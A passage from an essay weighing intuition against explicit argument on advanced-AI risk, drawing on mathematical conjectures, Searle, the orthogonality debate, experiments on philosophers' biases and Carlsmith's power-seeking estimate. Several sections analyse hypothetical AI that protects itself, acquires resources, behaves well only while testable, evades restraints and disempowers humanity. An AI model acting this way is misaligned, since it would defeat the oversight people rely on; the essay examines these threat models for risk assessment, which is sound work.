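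The problems that AI has settled may also be unrepresentative. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems it received. If disproofs are easier to find than proofs, the settled statements will include too many false ones. Gasarch, in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026), doubts that the difference between proof and disproof matters much, because refuting a conjecture can require infinitely many counterexamples, which is nearly as demanding as a general proof. That is true of some conjectures, but a single example refuted others.

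### Hunches and informal evidence

These beliefs relied on intuition to different degrees. The expectation that the matrix exponent would be 2 was close to a pure hunch. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) attributes opinions on the question to "a sense of how the world should be". The best known exponent had kept falling, but Quanta Magazine (2024) describes the progress since 1987 as small and hard-won, so the trend was no strong reason to expect exactly 2.

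Mathematicians had much more evidence for the Riemann hypothesis, including a good informal argument. The argument starts with the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, leaving out any divisible by a square larger than 1, such as 12, which is divisible by 4. Each remaining number counts as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors (1 has none, which counts as even) and −1 if it has an odd number. For *n* = 10 the total is −1. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that the size of this total grows no faster than *n* raised to any power above 1/2.

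In 1897 Franz Mertens made the stronger conjecture that for every *n* above 1 the total is smaller in size than √*n*. By 1979 computers had confirmed this for billions of values. But in 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it by showing that an exception must exist, without identifying one.

Thinking about coin tosses would have led to a better prediction than the billions of checks did. Suppose the additions and subtractions are as random as heads and tails. The total after *n* tosses is then usually comparable to √*n*, but it exceeds √*n* again and again if the tossing goes on forever. It still grows more slowly than *n* raised to any power above 1/2. The argument therefore favours the Riemann hypothesis, which remains unproved, and counts against the Mertens conjecture, which has been disproved. It isn't a proof, because prime factors are not coin tosses, but another person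 can examine it and object to a particular step.

Successful checks are good evidence for a statement only if they would probably have found an exception had there been one. If half of the false statements of some kind have a counterexample within the checked range, finding none there gives a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the statement. For the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the ratio would have been close to 1. Huiberts reports that the smallest counterexample in OpenAI's construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, a number with ten billion billion digits. Sendov's conjecture, about where the critical points of a polynomial lie, had much better support. Gasarch notes that before the full proof in 2026, mathematicians had proved it for every degree up to 8 and for all sufficiently large degrees, so a counterexample could only have had a degree in between.

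How strongly checked cases support a conjecture also depends on the branch of mathematics. When an AI model refuted a conjecture about transport networks in July 2026, the mathematician Chris Bowman-Scargill told HuffPost Greece (*Το ChatGPT κατέρριψε μαθηματική εικασία 30 ετών*) that there is a standing joke that almost every conjecture in graph theory, the study of networks, turns out false. He said that patterns in simple cases often persist in complicated ones in number theory and algebra, but that in graph theory the structure can change dramatically.

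Analogies have a mixed record too. Mathematicians had proved a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis in a simpler setting long before 2026, and the original also turned out to be true. Topologists had known since 1956 that exotic spheres exist in seven dimensions, which correctly suggested that they might exist in four. But in February 2026 Natura's *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* proved a relaxed version of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, in which paths may cut through the polyhedron as well as follow its edges, and nine months later the original turned out to be false.

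Failed attempts to refute a statement are often weaker evidence for it than they appear. The Jacobian conjecture concerns formulas that move points in space, and it implies that any such formula meeting a certain simple condition can be reversed. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, Alpöge refuted it in three dimensions with a formula short enough for a single post on X. In 2017, someone remarked on a mathematics forum that, for all anyone knew, a smart undergraduate could write down a counterexample. Anyone who looked in the right place could have found the formula, so decades without a counterexample were poor evidence that people had searched well.

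Two habits may explain such failures. Pak complains that mathematicians concentrate on proving conjectures and rarely look for counterexamples. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. How well a long-standing conjecture has been tested therefore depends on how many people have tried to disprove it, and how.

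### The consistency of arithmetic

In the 2012 discussion of *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?*, one participant warned against conclusions that rest mainly on intuition. Another replied by asking for a reason not based on intuition to believe that arithmetic is consistent, meaning that its standard axioms never lead to a contradiction. Almost every mathematician believes it is, but Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if the axioms are consistent, they are not enough to prove their own consistency, so any proof has to assume something more.

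The participant who had given the warning accepted that people sometimes have to rely on intuition, but gave several other reasons for this belief. Counting physical objects seems to follow the axioms, at least for numbers small enough to count. Mathematicians have long derived theorems from the axioms without finding a contradiction, and they know what to look for, having found contradictions in an early form of set theory. Almost everyone who has considered the question agrees. And Gerhard Gentzen proved that arithmetic is consistent using rules that are mostly weaker than those of arithmetic, plus one principle about infinite orderings.

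Each support has a gap, and the participant pointed out some of them. The axioms cover infinitely many numbers, far beyond anything physical. A fairly simple system can contain a contradiction that appears only after an enormously long chain of steps. Mathematicians learn from the same textbooks, so their agreement is not fully independent. A determined sceptic can also doubt Gentzen's extra principle. But the gaps are in different places. For example, a contradiction that takes too many steps to reach would explain why nobody has found one, but it would not explain what was wrong with Gentzen's proof.

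The belief that arithmetic is consistent has also survived a serious challenge. Edward Nelson, the best-known doubter, announced in 2011 that he had proved arithmetic inconsistent. Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk found an error in the argument, and Nelson withdrew it within days. Nelson could state his objection precisely enough for others to refute it, which is rarely possible in the dispute over whether advanced AI would be fatal.

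The participant thought that beliefs about AI had weaker support because far fewer people had considered the question, they did not share an intuition, and it was unclear what the counterpart of Gentzen's proof would be. More people have considered the question since, but they still disagree. The example shows that a person can reasonably be almost certain of something without a proof from agreed premises, but it does little to justify certainty about advanced AI that has only one source of support.

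### Whether the record carries over to advanced AI

Defenders of expert intuition can cite Ravenel's conjectures, most of which turned out to be true even though he had no feedback on them when he made them. If mathematicians can judge a statement years before anyone can prove or disprove it, an intuition about a question isn't worthless just because there has been no feedback on that question. Some claims about advanced AI are also partly mathematical, such as theorems about how an ideal agent would choose, and mathematicians' intuitions about those may be as good as their intuitions about other mathematics.

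But mathematicians get constant feedback on nearby problems. In *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?*, participants described how topology students test plausible statements against a stock of strange examples until their idea of what sounds plausible changes. Professionals keep learning this way. *ИИ помог доказать 31-летнюю математическую гипотезу многомерной геометрии* (2026) describes how the Microsoft researchers Zhao Song and Xinzhi Zhang proved a 1995 conjecture about high-dimensional shapes by using AI agents to explore more than 100 approaches, dropping the ones that failed and developing the promising ones. AI agents working without them on a similar budget did not find a proof, so the researchers' judgement of where to look seems to have helped, and they found out quickly when it was wrong.

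One participant in the 2012 discussion observed that people had hardly any actual AI to check their intuitions against. Researchers can now collect strange examples, as topologists do, but only from present systems, whereas a topologist's examples belong to the same subject as the statements she wants to judge.

Mathematicians also judge statements whose exact meaning stays the same for centuries, yet they were wrong about the exponential time hypothesis and the bunkbed conjecture after decades of thought. People who judge vaguer claims with less feedback should presumably expect to be wrong more often. Famous open problems are arguably a harsh test of mathematicians' intuition, because statements that yield easily to it tend to be proved early and never become famous. But the disputed claims about advanced AI are similar, in that nobody has settled them either.

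Extending a pattern is also riskier for AI because nobody yet has the experience to say whether present models are a good guide to far more capable ones. Mathematicians have learned from experience that small cases are a better guide in number theory than in graph theory. People who expect the good behaviour of present models to continue are assuming that AI is like number theory in this respect, while those who expect it to change abruptly are assuming that AI is like graph theory.

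## Whether intuitions about human minds apply to advanced artificial ones

People have plenty of practice at judging human minds. They guess what a colleague wants or whether a child is lying, and often learn within minutes whether they were right. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, many of these intuitions deserve some trust. But people have practised on one another and on a few kinds of animal, and the disputed claims about advanced AI concern minds that may be unlike either.

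Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, explains how intuitions about human minds could mislead us about artificial ones. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had vastly different personalities because we compare them with other people, but they would be very similar when compared with all the minds that could exist. Bostrom also borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers that showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently assumed, without thinking about it, that a giant insect would find her attractive.

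Bostrom argues that an alien would probably care about food, injury or its offspring because it would have evolved, whereas artificial minds in general need not care about any of these. But current AI models learn from human writing, so they may have more in common with us than an alien would.

### Three early judgements about thinking machines

The four scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop hoped for a significant advance from one summer's work. They were far too optimistic, but Armstrong and colleagues consider their proposal careful. The scientists divided the problem into parts and knew, for example, that a machine could not simply search through every possibility. They seem to have gone wrong by trusting a human sense of which tasks are hard. Computers were already doing calculations that took very able people great effort, while any child can follow a conversation, so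 the scientists had no obvious reason to expect English to be the harder problem for a machine.

Making machines think was much harder than the 1955 Dartmouth proposal on artificial intelligence suggested. People notice the effort of long division but not the processing that lets them recognise a face or understand a sentence, so their own experience is a poor guide to how much computation each task takes. The IBM 701, designed by Nathaniel Rochester, who co-wrote the proposal, had 73,728 bits of memory, enough to store about 1,500 words of English. Anyone who expected such a machine to think had to assume that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for thinking.

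As late as 2014, Armstrong and colleagues wrote that nobody had completed any of the Dartmouth tasks. By 2026 AI systems could converse fluently, prove famous conjectures and do some of the research used to build their successors. The Dartmouth scientists were right about what machines could eventually do but underestimated by decades how long it would take. They had also conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Engineers succeeded by training large networks on data, without first producing such a description.

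Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to AI research, foresaw its difficulties by considering how people think. In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he pointed out that people recognise objects without conscious reasoning and use context to understand ambiguous sentences. He thought computers worked too differently to do the same, and the programs of the following decades did struggle with these tasks. But Dreyfus also suggested that computers might be close to their limit, and that in the long run people would have to think of "non-digital automata". Digital computers now handle ambiguity and context well. His intuitions about people were largely correct, and so was his doubt about the programs of his day, but he was wrong to infer that no digital machine could acquire the same skills in another way.

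A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong's forum post about Dreyfus, called him a "stopped clock". Someone who always says that AI will fail will be right whenever it does, whether or not they understand why. The reply was that Dreyfus had given the right reasons. That is a good defence of his forecast for the 1960s and 1970s, but a weaker one of his judgement about machines in general, since nothing in his reasons suggested that a different method would work.

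In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a program that answers questions in Chinese as well as a person could. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room and carries out the program's instructions by hand. The answers are perfect, but he understands none of them, and there is nobody else in the room who could. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that our reaction to the room is a reliable guide to computer programs. Anyone who suspects that the whole system might understand Chinese, even though the man inside doesn't, can reject it. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it produces, so at one operation a second, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to produce the first. He could fairly answer that speed makes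 no difference to understanding, but people who picture a man leafing through a rule book are picturing something very different from the real case.

Searle put no limit on how well a machine could behave, so no machine's performance can refute him. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless drew three predictions from the intuitions behind his paper. One was that AI researchers of the time were wrong to think their programs understood words such as "block" and "pick up" when they used symbols with those labels, and that this approach would fail. It did fail to produce general intelligence. Another was that philosophical progress on the difference between handling symbols and understanding them might help engineers build better AI. Armstrong and colleagues counted this as correct because researchers had abandoned the old approach. That seems generous, since language models succeeded much more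 because of data and computing power than because of any philosophical account of meaning.

For the remaining prediction, they imagined two teams trying to build a machine that could pass for a person in conversation, one by programming ordinary computers and the other by using brain-like components. If only the second machine could really understand, and if understanding is hard to fake, the second team should have the advantage. In 2014 it was too early to judge. Ordinary digital chips have since won, although the comparison is unfair because they received far more money. The networks that run on them borrow the idea of connected neurons, but they are still programs in Searle's sense. Either today's models understand what they write and Searle's intuition was wrong, or they don't and understanding was much easier to fake than the prediction assumed. In both cases, the intuition was a poor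 guide to what machines would be able to do, which is mainly what the claims about advanced AI concern.

### Whether a brilliant machine could keep a stupid goal

In 2012 Muehlhauser and Goertzel disagreed about a hypothetical machine whose goal was to fill the universe with images of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, which allows this goal as readily as any other. But he felt the goal was stupid and somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that he did not know what this meant, and that the goal was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's own goals.

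When pressed, Goertzel gave something closer to an argument. He said that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real intelligent system would probably run partly on processes it did not deliberate about, and its goals might drift as it interacted with the world. In his view, a machine free to revise its goals based on experience would be very unlikely to end up with this goal.

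Bostrom's paper defends the opposing view, the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, and this skill can serve any end. He draws on David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume is right, a machine could learn that everyone hated its goal and keep pursuing it. Bostrom adds that the thesis could hold even if Hume is wrong, for example because a strong enough desire might override any motivation that came from beliefs.

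He also considered Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on Wednesday. We may call him irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning, which is the only ability the thesis requires.

A machine that wants Mickey Mouse images has a reason to keep wanting them, since it would make fewer if its goal changed. This is a difficulty for Goertzel's idea of drift. Bostrom makes the same point about goals in general but allows exceptions. An agent might change a goal to win the trust of others, or because the goal took up too much memory. He also observes that people often seem content to let their own goals drift. But even if Goertzel is right about drift, a machine's goals need not move towards anything good for people. His argument makes one ridiculous goal less likely, but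 he still needs his sense of cosmic harmony, or the effects of a good upbringing, to make kindness likely.

In the second part of his dialogue with Muehlhauser, which turned to Bostrom's paper, Goertzel asked why anyone should care what was possible "in principle". He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", that intelligence and goals are closely related in practice. This is compatible with Bostrom's thesis. If one highly intelligent machine in a million kept a goal like the Mickey Mouse one, Bostrom would be right that the combination is possible and Goertzel would be right not to expect it. Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote that his thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy to give a machine any goal we liked. The thesis therefore counters the view that great intelligence guarantees goodness, but it isn't evidence about which goals a machine is likely to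 have.

Armstrong and colleagues made a similar distinction about Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources whatever their original goals. They thought he had given strong evidence that such a system *could* behave this way, but that he needed further assumptions to show that it very likely would.

Bostrom's argument that a harmful goal is likely relied partly on a separate claim that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Goertzel objected that Bostrom gave no evidence for this. A reader of the dialogue pointed out that some people happily devote their lives to pi, so the goal is probably not too stupid for an intelligent mind. But no human obsession closely resembles the machine's, because these people also care about other things, such as their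 friends, and the machine in Bostrom's example has no other goal.

Current models give Goertzel's objection some support. Developers have produced systems that discuss fairness and loyalty much as people do, without first writing out human values. They would struggle to make such a model care only about pi. But a model can discuss fairness without wanting it, so these systems are better evidence of what models know than of what they would pursue.

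Goertzel illustrated his doubt about the word "optimizing" by saying that a dog might think of a person as an "eating and mating power". The dog would be right that people eat and mate, but it would miss most of what they do. The comparison is a good warning against confidence, but it also applies to Goertzel's own ideas. If "optimizing" is as crude as the dog's concept, "benevolent" and "stupid" may be too. A crude concept can still be good enough for one purpose. A deer that knows only that people eat deer understands very little about them, but it knows enough to have good reason to avoid them.

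One reader of the dialogue between Muehlhauser and Goertzel suggested that neither man knew anything useful about which goals are compatible with very great power to reshape the world. On this view, we have no reason to think that such power by itself favours or opposes what people value. This view seems closer to the evidence than either man's intuition. It also means that Muehlhauser can't support "almost certainly" unless he shows independently that few of the goals engineers might produce would leave room for people.

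### What training does for philosophers' intuitions

Philosophers spend years thinking about imaginary cases. If this practice improves their intuitions, their views about strange minds such as advanced AI might deserve extra weight. Researchers have tested part of this idea by asking whether philosophers are less easily swayed than other people by irrelevant factors.

In a standard moral dilemma, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and someone can flip a switch to send it down a sidetrack, where it will kill one person instead. In another version, someone can save the five only by pushing a hiker in front of the boxcar. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, varied the order in which people read such cases. They compared professional philosophers with academics in other fields and people outside universities (Schwitzgebel, *Instability of Philosophers'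 Judgments*, 2011). The order changed all three groups' judgements by similar amounts.

They then looked for conditions under which expertise would help. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated flipping the switch on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average rating was 3.2 if they read that case first, and 4.2 if they read it after a case in which someone pushed or dropped a person into the boxcar's path. The share who gave switching and pushing the same rating rose from 24% when the switch came first to 45% when pushing did. The philosophers' judgements shifted about as much as the other participants'.

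Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a plan with a certain result and a gamble with the same average number of deaths. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the descriptions gave the number of people who would be saved, and 79% did when they gave the number who would die. Among the others, the figures were 43% and 83%. Half the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were encouraged to consider other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effects. Familiarity with the problem, claimed expertise and a previously stable opinion did not reduce them either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found this surprising and still suspected that some level of expertise must help. They also did not replicate their 2012 finding that the order of the cases affected which general moral principles philosophers endorsed afterwards.

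Machery (2012), in *Expertise and Intuitions about Reference*, tested a different kind of intuition, about whom a name refers to. In his story, a student called Ivy has heard only that Tsu Ch'ung Chih was the first to work out the exact times of the solstices. In fact, he stole the discovery. Machery asked 272 linguists and philosophers of language, and 26 educated people outside these fields, whether Ivy is talking about the thief or the real discoverer when she uses the name. About 86% of the philosophers of language and specialists in meaning said the thief, compared with 69% of those who study discourse, the history of languages or language in society, and 77% of the outsiders.

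Machery reasoned that if expertise made these intuitions more reliable, it should shift every expert group's answers in the same direction. Instead, each group's answers seemed to shift towards what its field had taught it to notice. That reading is plausible, but the sample of outsiders was tiny, and the differences between it and each expert group could have been due to chance. People may also choose a field because they already share its outlook.

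These results count against the expertise defence, the claim that surveys of ordinary people can't discredit the intuitions of trained philosophers. In *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010) had already reviewed research on expertise and found no good reason to think that better concepts, mastery of established theories or practice with hypothetical cases would protect philosophers from the mistakes other people make. *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status of Philosophical Expertise* replies that studies of other professions, which emphasise direct feedback, do not justify this scepticism.

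Rini (2015), in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, objected that philosophers know the boxcar cases well and most other people don't, so the two groups are not doing the same task. A philosopher may be recalling an old debate while everyone else is reacting to something new. This criticism is fair, and it makes the studies weak evidence about how philosophers handle unfamiliar cases. But advanced AI is unfamiliar to everyone, and the critics of these experiments have not shown that philosophers judge it better than other people do.

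In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five kinds of misleading presentation on moral philosophers and lay people, with slightly more encouraging results. Overall, the presentation affected both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. But in a story about diverting a shark, mentioning the swimmers who would be saved rather than the fisherman who would be killed significantly changed only the lay people's answers. Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledged that this result would not remain significant after correcting for multiple tests. They also noted that philosophers cannot tell by reflection alone which of their intuitions are better.

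Some intuitions about language can be checked against behaviour. Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, compared people's intuitions about names with how people used them. Earlier studies had led them to expect the intuitions to be unreliable, but they did not find this. They did find more evidence that small changes of wording can have unpredictable effects. An intuition about a machine that nobody has built cannot be checked against behaviour in this way.

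These experiments show that years of practice with imaginary cases are a poor substitute for feedback, but they don't show that philosophers' intuitions are worthless, and none of them was about artificial minds. Someone who reads about Salamon's mind picked at random, and then about Goertzel's machine raised like a child, may find the machine less reassuring than someone who reads about it first. As a simple precaution, people could try the cases in another order and describe them in other words before relying on such a reaction, although the 2015 results suggest that reflection alone will not remove the effect.

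### Whether a machine raised well turns out kind

Goertzel expected a completed OpenCog to begin as "a sort of idiot savant childlike mind" that people would then teach about the world, roughly as parents and teachers teach children. Upbringing works on children partly because they already want affection and dislike disapproval, and a machine need not start with either trait. Bostrom thought that a machine made by copying a human brain might inherit human motives. Language models fall somewhere in between. They aren't copies of a brain, but they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal about right and wrong.

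Alignment training, which developers use to make a model behave as they intend, is the closest present equivalent of an upbringing. Goertzel takes its effects on language models as a hint that machines can learn values, but those effects would also have to carry over to situations unlike any used in training.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the futurist Ray Kurzweil imagined people and machines sharing one society. Discussing the book, Armstrong and colleagues thought people would readily attribute feelings to machines, as they already have to trees, storms and simple chat programs. They were less sure that social ties would hold such a society together, because pressures that work on people may not work on an alien mind. Upbringing relies on the same pressures, so a machine could seem to respond like a child even if those pressures didn't affect it.

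When a person is kind in many different situations, we reasonably expect them to be kind in the next one, because we know a lot about how consistent human character is across situations. We know much less about this in AI models, so it would be unwise to assume that a model which behaves well in one setting has a good character in the human sense.

Good behaviour in present models does not settle what an advanced AI would do. Researchers can test a model only in situations they can create, and they can't create one in which it is truly beyond their control. A model that cares about people and a model that has merely learned what its trainers reward could behave identically in every test, but differently once nobody could correct them. Bad test results would not refute Goertzel's claim either, since developers may find better methods and his claim was about a different design.

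People also disagree about how reliable the training would have to be. Suppose it carries over to 99% of new kinds of situation, and an advanced AI meets 200 of them. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With present models, developers can usually find a failure and retrain the model. Goertzel could still be optimistic despite the 87% if he thought people could do the same with an advanced AI, or that its failures would be minor. Muehlhauser expected such a machine to get around any restraints people put on it, in which case one serious failure might be enough to cause a disaster.

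## Which to trust when an explicit argument and an intuition disagree

Someone who wants to rely less on a general feeling about advanced AI can list each thing that would have to happen for it to end in disaster, then estimate them one at a time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), written while he worked at Open Philanthropy. He made the report public in April 2021 and added a note in May 2022. It concerns machines that make and carry out plans, understand what more power would allow them to do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. The table shows how probable he thought each premise was by 2070, assuming the ones above it were true.

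| Premise | Probability | His main considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can build such machines at a price somebody will pay | 65% | His own forecast of AI progress, informed by colleagues' research |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Planning seems useful for many tasks, though specialised systems might do instead |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but look attractive to use | 40% | Developers cannot directly choose a machine's aims, but tests may reveal many problems |
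| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Careless developers put pressure on careful ones, though smaller accidents may give warning |
| This grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | People may still recover after damage on that scale |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | He had not thought about this one very much |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%, but each figure is a judgement, and Carlsmith called them unstable and subjective. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. He also tried to allow for a vague sense that such specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and for having discussed AI mostly with people who were already worried about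 it. By May 2022 his total was above 10%.

An explicit argument of this kind divides one large intuition into six smaller ones, which other people can challenge separately. For example, a reader who raises the third premise from 40% to 80% can see that this alone doubles the final probability.

### Two ways that multiplying can mislead

An argument can seem plausible at every step and still be weak. If it has ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, the chance that they all hold is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Someone who checks the steps one at a time may find little to object to and be nearly convinced.

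An explicit argument's answer can also be very sensitive to small changes in its inputs. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten propositions that together favour signing up for cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. According to *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), an essay by Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Hanson thought each was 50% to 80% likely. Multiplying ten probabilities of 80% gives 11%, while multiplying ten of 50% gives 0.1%. Karnofsky worried more that the result would be wrong by a factor of thousands if one of the ten really had a chance of one in 100,000, or if Hanson had left out a condition that unlikely.

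Yudkowsky has warned of the opposite error, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. The standard example, in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance at 75%.

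Suppose, using invented numbers, that a candidate must pass six stages and has a 30% chance of having strong support. The chance of passing each stage is 95% with strong support and 30% with weak support, so the chance of passing the first is about 50%. A forecaster who keeps using 50% for all six stages gets a 1.6% chance of passing them all. The true chance is 22%, because each pass makes it more likely that the candidate has strong support. After four passes, strong support is almost certain, and the chance of passing the fifth stage is about 94%.

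People make this mistake even when they know the rule, because they struggle to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier stages really happened. According to Arbital, people also overlook alternative routes to the same outcome, a motivated sceptic can always add another stage, and people prefer middling probabilities. To express 80% confidence in a claim with four equally likely stages, a person must give each stage almost 95%, which sounds rash to anyone who has read about overconfidence.

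Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use this style of reasoning. Jeff Kaufman disagreed in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's own calculation about cryonics an egregious example of the fallacy, but Kaufman had made each figure conditional on the earlier ones and had hoped the result would favor cryonics. He pointed out that people routinely use the method to estimate how many potential customers will complete a purchase, and that it works much better than guessing the total. But they usually have data on each step and soon learn the result, so this success only slightly supports using the method on advanced AI.

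Kaufman is right about the mathematics. For three premises, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B),

and it holds however many premises there are. The difficulty is in supplying the conditional figures. Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises, for example, may have a common cause. If machines turn out to be very hard to control, all three become more likely. A reader should therefore try to imagine a world in which power-seeking machines have already done $1 trillion of damage despite everybody's precautions, and then ask whether 40% is still the right figure for what follows.

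Carlsmith knew about this problem and checked his answer by restating the argument with three premises. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again makes about 5%. He acknowledged that this was weak reassurance, because he was already used to the longer version. He also noted that his total was a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and he would have added a percentage point or two for this. But using fewer premises can also mislead, because a single broad premise can hide several things that all have to happen.

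### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky distinguishes two ways of reaching a decision. In sequence thinking, a person builds a single model, puts a best guess into each part, and accepts the conclusion. In cluster thinking, the person considers the decision from several perspectives, notes what each one implies, and limits the influence of the less certain ones, so an uncertain argument can't outweigh everything else, however large the benefit it implies.

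His example compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one whose research might improve the odds that people eventually settle space. A sequence thinker cuts the estimate for the space charity by 95% because it is speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts prefer the vaccines, and by another 95% because charities like the vaccine one have a better record. That leaves 1/8,000 of the original figure. She cuts the vaccine estimate to a quarter. She still chooses the space charity if its original figure was more than 2,000 times higher, which it easily could be if it includes a guess about the value of everyone who might ever live in space. A cluster thinker treats the whole calculation as one uncertain reason to favour the space charity and chooses the vaccines.

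Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking usually produces better decisions than sequence thinking, because one bad guess can't ruin the result. He compares sequence thinking to the reasoning of a drunk person who concludes that they should jump from a height. They should refuse to jump even if they can't find the mistake, because they would be looking for it with the same impaired judgement. But he thinks sequence thinking is better for discovering new ideas, explaining them and understanding a subject deeply. He relies mainly on it when people have examined every part of a model thoroughly, as they have in some kinds of engineering. When uncertainty is high, he considers both styles "dominated by intuition", and he doesn't think it is obviously wiser to trust a guess about the value of settling space than a feeling about which charity to support.

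This advice is more about what to do than what to believe. A cluster thinker can choose the vaccines without deciding how likely people are to settle space, and can decline to act on Carlsmith's figure without showing that it is wrong. Cluster thinking also tends to favour whatever seems normal. That is often sensible, but most people's expectations of AI progress have recently been too low.

### When a conclusion feels absurd

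The best reason to keep consulting intuition is that a model contains only what its builder thought to include, while an experienced person's reaction to the result can draw on everything else that person knows. For example, a well-known "proof" that 1 equals 2 looks valid until one notices that it divides by zero, but a reader is right to reject the conclusion even before finding that step.

But a conclusion can also feel absurd just because it is unfamiliar. Karnofsky says he at first resisted several ideas he later considered extremely important, including the gains from letting workers move more freely and some people's views about which global catastrophes to worry about most. He took them for naive chains of logic and underestimated how much research lay behind them. His change of mind suggests that he had first reacted mostly to how the arguments looked, though it doesn't prove the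 ideas right.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith recalls that when somebody mentioned the risk from AI to him in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later accepted the argument but could not feel worried, and for some time he took this as a sign that the argument might be wrong.

He came to give this sign less weight after watching how his feelings changed. He had long expected researchers to put AI characters into a simulated human setting. In 2023 a team did so, with 25 characters who held a Valentine's Day party. He then felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation, although he had learned almost nothing he did not already expect. He also points out that most people do not feel that they are going to die, and that nobody should take this lack of feeling as evidence that they won't.

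### Alarm that a person can foresee

Carlsmith concluded from this that if people can tell that later evidence will alarm them, and they trust the judgement they will have then, they should already be more worried. In probability theory, a person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they may hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

His example concerns GPT-6, which was then a future model. Suppose someone is 80% sure that it will be frighteningly capable, and would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. The present estimate should be

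0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

If the same person relies only on how they feel today, the distant model may not seem very frightening, and they may give 20% instead of 50%, which makes the result 18%. If they would say 50% on meeting the model, 18% is too low by their own later standard.

Carlsmith found this mistake in his own report. He had given a 65% chance that somebody would build machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, and a 5% chance of catastrophe. Together these imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if somebody builds the machines, so on seeing them built he would have had to feel 92% sure of avoiding one. He expected to be more frightened than that, so he decided that 5% had been too low.

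The averaging rule also limits how much people can expect their estimates to change. A person should see at most a 1/*x* chance that their estimate will ever grow *x* times larger, because a higher chance would by itself pull the average above the present estimate. Someone at 1% should see at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. Or suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe below 1 in 1,000, but would go above 1% if a leading journal published the case for it. If the sceptic sees a 10% chance of such a paper, the present estimate should already be above 1 in 1,000. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

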